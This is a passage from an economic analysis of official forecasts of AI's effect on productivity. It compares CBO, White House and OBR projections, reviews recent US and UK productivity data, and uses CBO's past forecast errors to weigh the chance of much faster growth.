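| CBO | February 2026 | 2.2 in 2026, then 1.8 to 2036 | 0.1 points a year |
| White House | 2026 | 3.0 to 2036 | Not given separately |
| OBR | October 2026 | About 1.5 to 2031 | 0.2 points a year in the medium term |

*The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that CBO applies its adjustment for AI from 2026 to 2036. Even with AI included, CBO expects potential output to grow more slowly after 2030. Its growth forecast for the years after 2026 is about the same as it was in January 2025, because it now expects the labour force to grow more slowly. CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer people of working age by 2035 (Bove 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs*). It stopped adding new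 economic data on 3 December 2025, so its view of AI is a year old.

The White House expects the adult population to grow by only 0.5% a year, compared with 1.4% from 1953 to 2019, so nearly all of the 3% economic growth it forecasts must come from productivity. It forecasts that output per hour outside farming will grow by 2.9% a year through 2036, compared with 2.1% from 1953 to 2019 and 1.9% from the end of 2019 to mid-2025. The White House attributes the faster growth it expects to deregulation, tax cuts that encourage investment, and AI, but does not estimate how much each will contribute. It points out that productivity grew this fast from 1948 to 1963. Growth came close to that pace in the boom of the 1990s, which lasted less than a decade.

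In its latest outlook, published on 28 October 2026, the OBR expects higher energy prices to hold trend productivity growth down to 0.7% in 2027. It expects growth to recover to 1.1% in 2031, or about 0.9% without AI. A year earlier, the OBR had projected that growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The small improvement since March comes mainly from stronger business investment, and the OBR has left its medium-term forecast of total factor productivity (TFP) growth unchanged.

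Other forecasters are closer to CBO than to the White House. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025) compared the three American forecasts made that summer and found that the administration's path for GDP rose well above both CBO's and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* reports that the Federal Reserve's December 2025 projections were somewhat more optimistic than CBO's for the next few years. For the world economy, the OBR relies on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and expects growth of 3.0% in 2026, down from 3.4% in 2025, and around 3% a year after that. In July 2026 the IMF credited AI with some of the momentum in the technology sector, which was partly offsetting the damage from higher energy prices.

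The Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would raise productivity enough to justify lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan reported that CBO's small estimate of the AI boost undercut this argument. CBO also projects that rates will be higher in the long run than in the past decade, partly because of federal debt and partly because faster productivity growth will push them up.

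### How CBO arrives at a tenth of a point

CBO's projection relies on a 25-year average of TFP growth that already includes the gains from smartphones, online shopping and cloud computing, so CBO adds AI as a separate adjustment. CBO (2025) describes an adjustment of this kind for immigration. In that adjustment, new workers with scientific and technical training raise innovation a little more each year for a decade, while a large inflow of younger and less educated workers lowers average productivity for about five years.

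CBO (2026) links its AI adjustment to the spread of generative AI, so the benefit grows as more firms adopt the technology. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year adds up to the additional 1% of output that CBO expects by 2036.

Economists often build estimates of this size from the tasks that workers do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which in simplified form is

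gain in TFP = share of economic activity that AI affects × average cost saving.

Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and it takes its estimate of cost savings from studies of businesses that already use AI. CBO's total gain of 1% would result if, for example, AI affected 10% of activity and cut its cost by 10%. Doubling both figures would raise the gain to 4%, or about 0.4 percentage points a year over a decade. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show how much the result depends on two uncertain numbers. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated a gain of no more than about 0.7% over ten years.

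This type of calculation can hardly produce explosive growth. Even if AI halved the cost of everything the economy makes, output from the same inputs would double only once, which is about 7% a year over ten years. The method also counts only what AI saves on work that people already do, using tools that firms have already tried. It leaves out AI that speeds up research, which drives growth in many of the models that predict an explosion. A small result is therefore partly due to the choice of method and is weak evidence against a much larger effect.

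### What economists expect when asked directly

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, would assume "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" than the agency does if he were writing a forecast now, according to Columbia Gorge News, though he doubted that anybody could know. He also warned that faster growth would improve the federal budget only if the government did nothing about the disruption AI caused, and he thought such inaction unlikely.

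Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were also cautious, since their forecast of around 4% growth by 2050 assumed rapid AI progress rather than the most likely future.

CBO lists AI's effect on growth among the main uncertainties in its forecast, but neither CBO nor the OBR gives a probability of growth reaching 10% or more. An official forecaster could make little use of others' estimates, because Clancy's 10% to 20% and Besiroglu's 65% would lead to very different budgets.

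### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This equals the average for 1953–2019, and looks fast only compared with the weak years after the financial crisis.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines the rise in US productivity growth from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022. Output has grown at nearly the same pace in both periods. Productivity growth has risen because firms have added far fewer hours of work, with labour input growing about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than before.

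Technology that replaces workers could have this effect. But Luck found that capital growth had slowed too, which would be odd if firms were replacing people with machines on a large scale. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output itself accelerated, from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

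Luck's explanation is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and then let their workforces shrink. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. Luck also tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, but none predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated.

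If Luck is right, much of the pickup is a one-off gain that will end once firms have no surplus workers left. The evidence is fairly good for the early part of the period, but the industry figures stop in 2024, so they can't show what AI did in 2025 or 2026. The explanation also gets weaker with time, because firms can't still be working off the surplus labour of 2021 at the end of the decade. If productivity growth stays above 2% until then, something else must be supporting it.

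The pickup is also too small and too recent to count statistically as a break. With noise of 1.5 points a year, average growth over three and a half years has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the average for 2013–2019 has one of nearly 0.6. The difference between the two periods is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because firms' spending on data centres and computers adds to GDP even if it turns out to be a poor investment. Computers and communications equipment accounted for nearly all of the 9.5% rise in business equipment investment in 2025, according to the White House. Investment in data-centre buildings grew by 20.1%, but it was such a small part of the economy that it added only about 0.03 percentage points to growth. But imported equipment doesn't count as American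 output, and imports of capital goods other than vehicles rose by 15.7%.

### Britain's new measure

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice the rate the OBR expects for 2031, but the two figures use different measures of hours.

The Office for National Statistics had relied on a household survey that overstated working hours, mostly because it recorded too little annual leave. Its new method combines more sources and assumes that people take all the holiday they are entitled to, which the OBR calls a strong assumption. On the new measure, output per hour grew by 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 0.4% on the old one. The revision makes some of the OBR's earlier forecasts look less over-optimistic. The OBR finished its October forecast before the new figures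 came out, so its 1.1% growth forecast for 2031, which includes the boost from AI, is only slightly above the 2010 to 2024 average on the new measure.

The revision did not make anyone in Britain richer. It raised estimated growth in output per worker, which matters more for wages and tax revenue, from 0.6% to 0.7% a year.

Even on a consistent measure, growth has been erratic.

| Year to | Growth in output per hour, new measure |
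|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 2.5% |

About half of the latest annual increase came in a single quarter, for which only a first estimate exists. Since 2019, output per hour has risen 8.8% on the new measure, or about 1.2% a year, compared with 3.4% on the old survey, or about 0.5% a year.

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite the Financial Times's suggestion that AI adoption may have helped, along with businesses coping better than expected with the conflict in Iran. The OBR looked for signs of AI by comparing industries. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6% from late 2024 to mid-2026, up from 5.6% before the pandemic, and growth also picked up in professional and technical services. But growth rose by about as much in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less so far, and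 in finance it fell from 2.5% to 0.3%. In September 2026 only 30% of British businesses said they used any AI, though this was double the share two years earlier.

### An error band for CBO's projection

CBO regularly checks its old forecasts against what happened. Its July 2025 update covers forecasts made since 1976 and compares them with those of the administration, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a monthly survey of private forecasters. The table gives errors from the 2023 edition for forecasts of average output growth over five years that were made from 1979 to 2018.

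| Percentage points | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (positive means too high) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error, ignoring direction | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

CBO calculates the root mean square error by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large misses count for more than small ones. It uses 1.2 points as its own margin of error, probably because its forecasts go back further than this comparison does.

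CBO's current projections imply average growth of about 1.9% a year from 2026 to 2030. There is about a two-thirds chance that growth will be within 1.2 points of that, between 0.7% and 3.1%. CBO's own range for the longer period to 2036 is similar. It sees a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP will grow by 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024, which is roughly 0.5% to 3% in real terms if inflation is a little above 2%.

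This range is wide enough to include another break like those of the 1970s and 1990s. Nonfarm businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so a 1.5-point rise or fall in their productivity growth would move GDP growth by about 1.1 points, to 3.0% or 0.8%, both just inside the range. The range is this wide partly because CBO overestimated growth in the late 1970s and underestimated it in the late 1990s.

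The same errors aren't enough to estimate the probability of 10% annual growth, because that would be more than eight points above the forecast and CBO has never made a five-year error anywhere near that large. Any estimate therefore depends on the distribution assumed for errors larger than those on record. The chance of growth averaging 10% over five years is less than one in ten billion under a normal distribution, but about one in 450 under a fatter-tailed one (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom) with the same two-thirds range. Both distributions fit the middle of CBO's record about equally well, and the record contains no errors large enough to show which is more accurate at 10%.

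CBO's record is also shorter than it looks, because its forecasts from 1976 to 2018 overlap and cover only about nine separate five-year periods. If each period had a 28% chance of explosive growth, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in all nine. The longer history of rich economies rules out a chance that high in the past, but it can't show whether AI has changed that chance.

### What the record is good for

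CBO's five-year forecasts of average growth have typically missed by less than a percentage point. The administration's forecasts have been less accurate and more optimistic, under presidents of both parties. Private forecasters have used much the same approach as CBO and done about as well. People who predicted a new era of growth or stagnation mostly did worse when their predictions had a clear time frame.

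This record helps in choosing between the White House and CBO forecasts. The White House expects growth to average 3.2% from 2026 to 2030. If CBO's errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of growth at least that high is about one in seven. Administrations have on average forecast growth 0.3 percentage points higher than CBO has, and the gap is now about 1.3 points. The White House could still be right, but AI and the administration's policies would have to raise productivity growth to a rate that the United States has not sustained for eleven years at a stretch since the 1960s.

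CBO's small average error is less impressive than it seems, though, because a forecaster can miss every change in the trend and still have an average error near zero. CBO's forecasts were too high after one break and too low after another, and over four decades those errors largely cancelled out.

The forecasting record is little evidence for or against growth of 10% or more. Suppose CBO believed there was a 5% chance that growth would average 10% over the next five years, and otherwise kept its usual forecast and margin of error. Its median forecast would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, slightly less than its present adjustment for AI. The mean would rise by 0.4 points, but CBO aims for the median. CBO's past accuracy is a reason to trust its forecast in the other 95% of cases, but it can't show whether 5% is the right probability.

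A central forecast still suits CBO's main job of estimating the budget. Luck reports that CBO estimates a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth would change federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, so even the present AI adjustment matters. CBO could publish scenarios with their own assumptions about AI to cover larger effects. The OBR already calculates what would happen if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher or lower than it expects. Annual borrowing would be about £50 billion lower with faster growth and £40 billion higher with slower growth, but even the faster case has British productivity growing by only about 1.5% a year.
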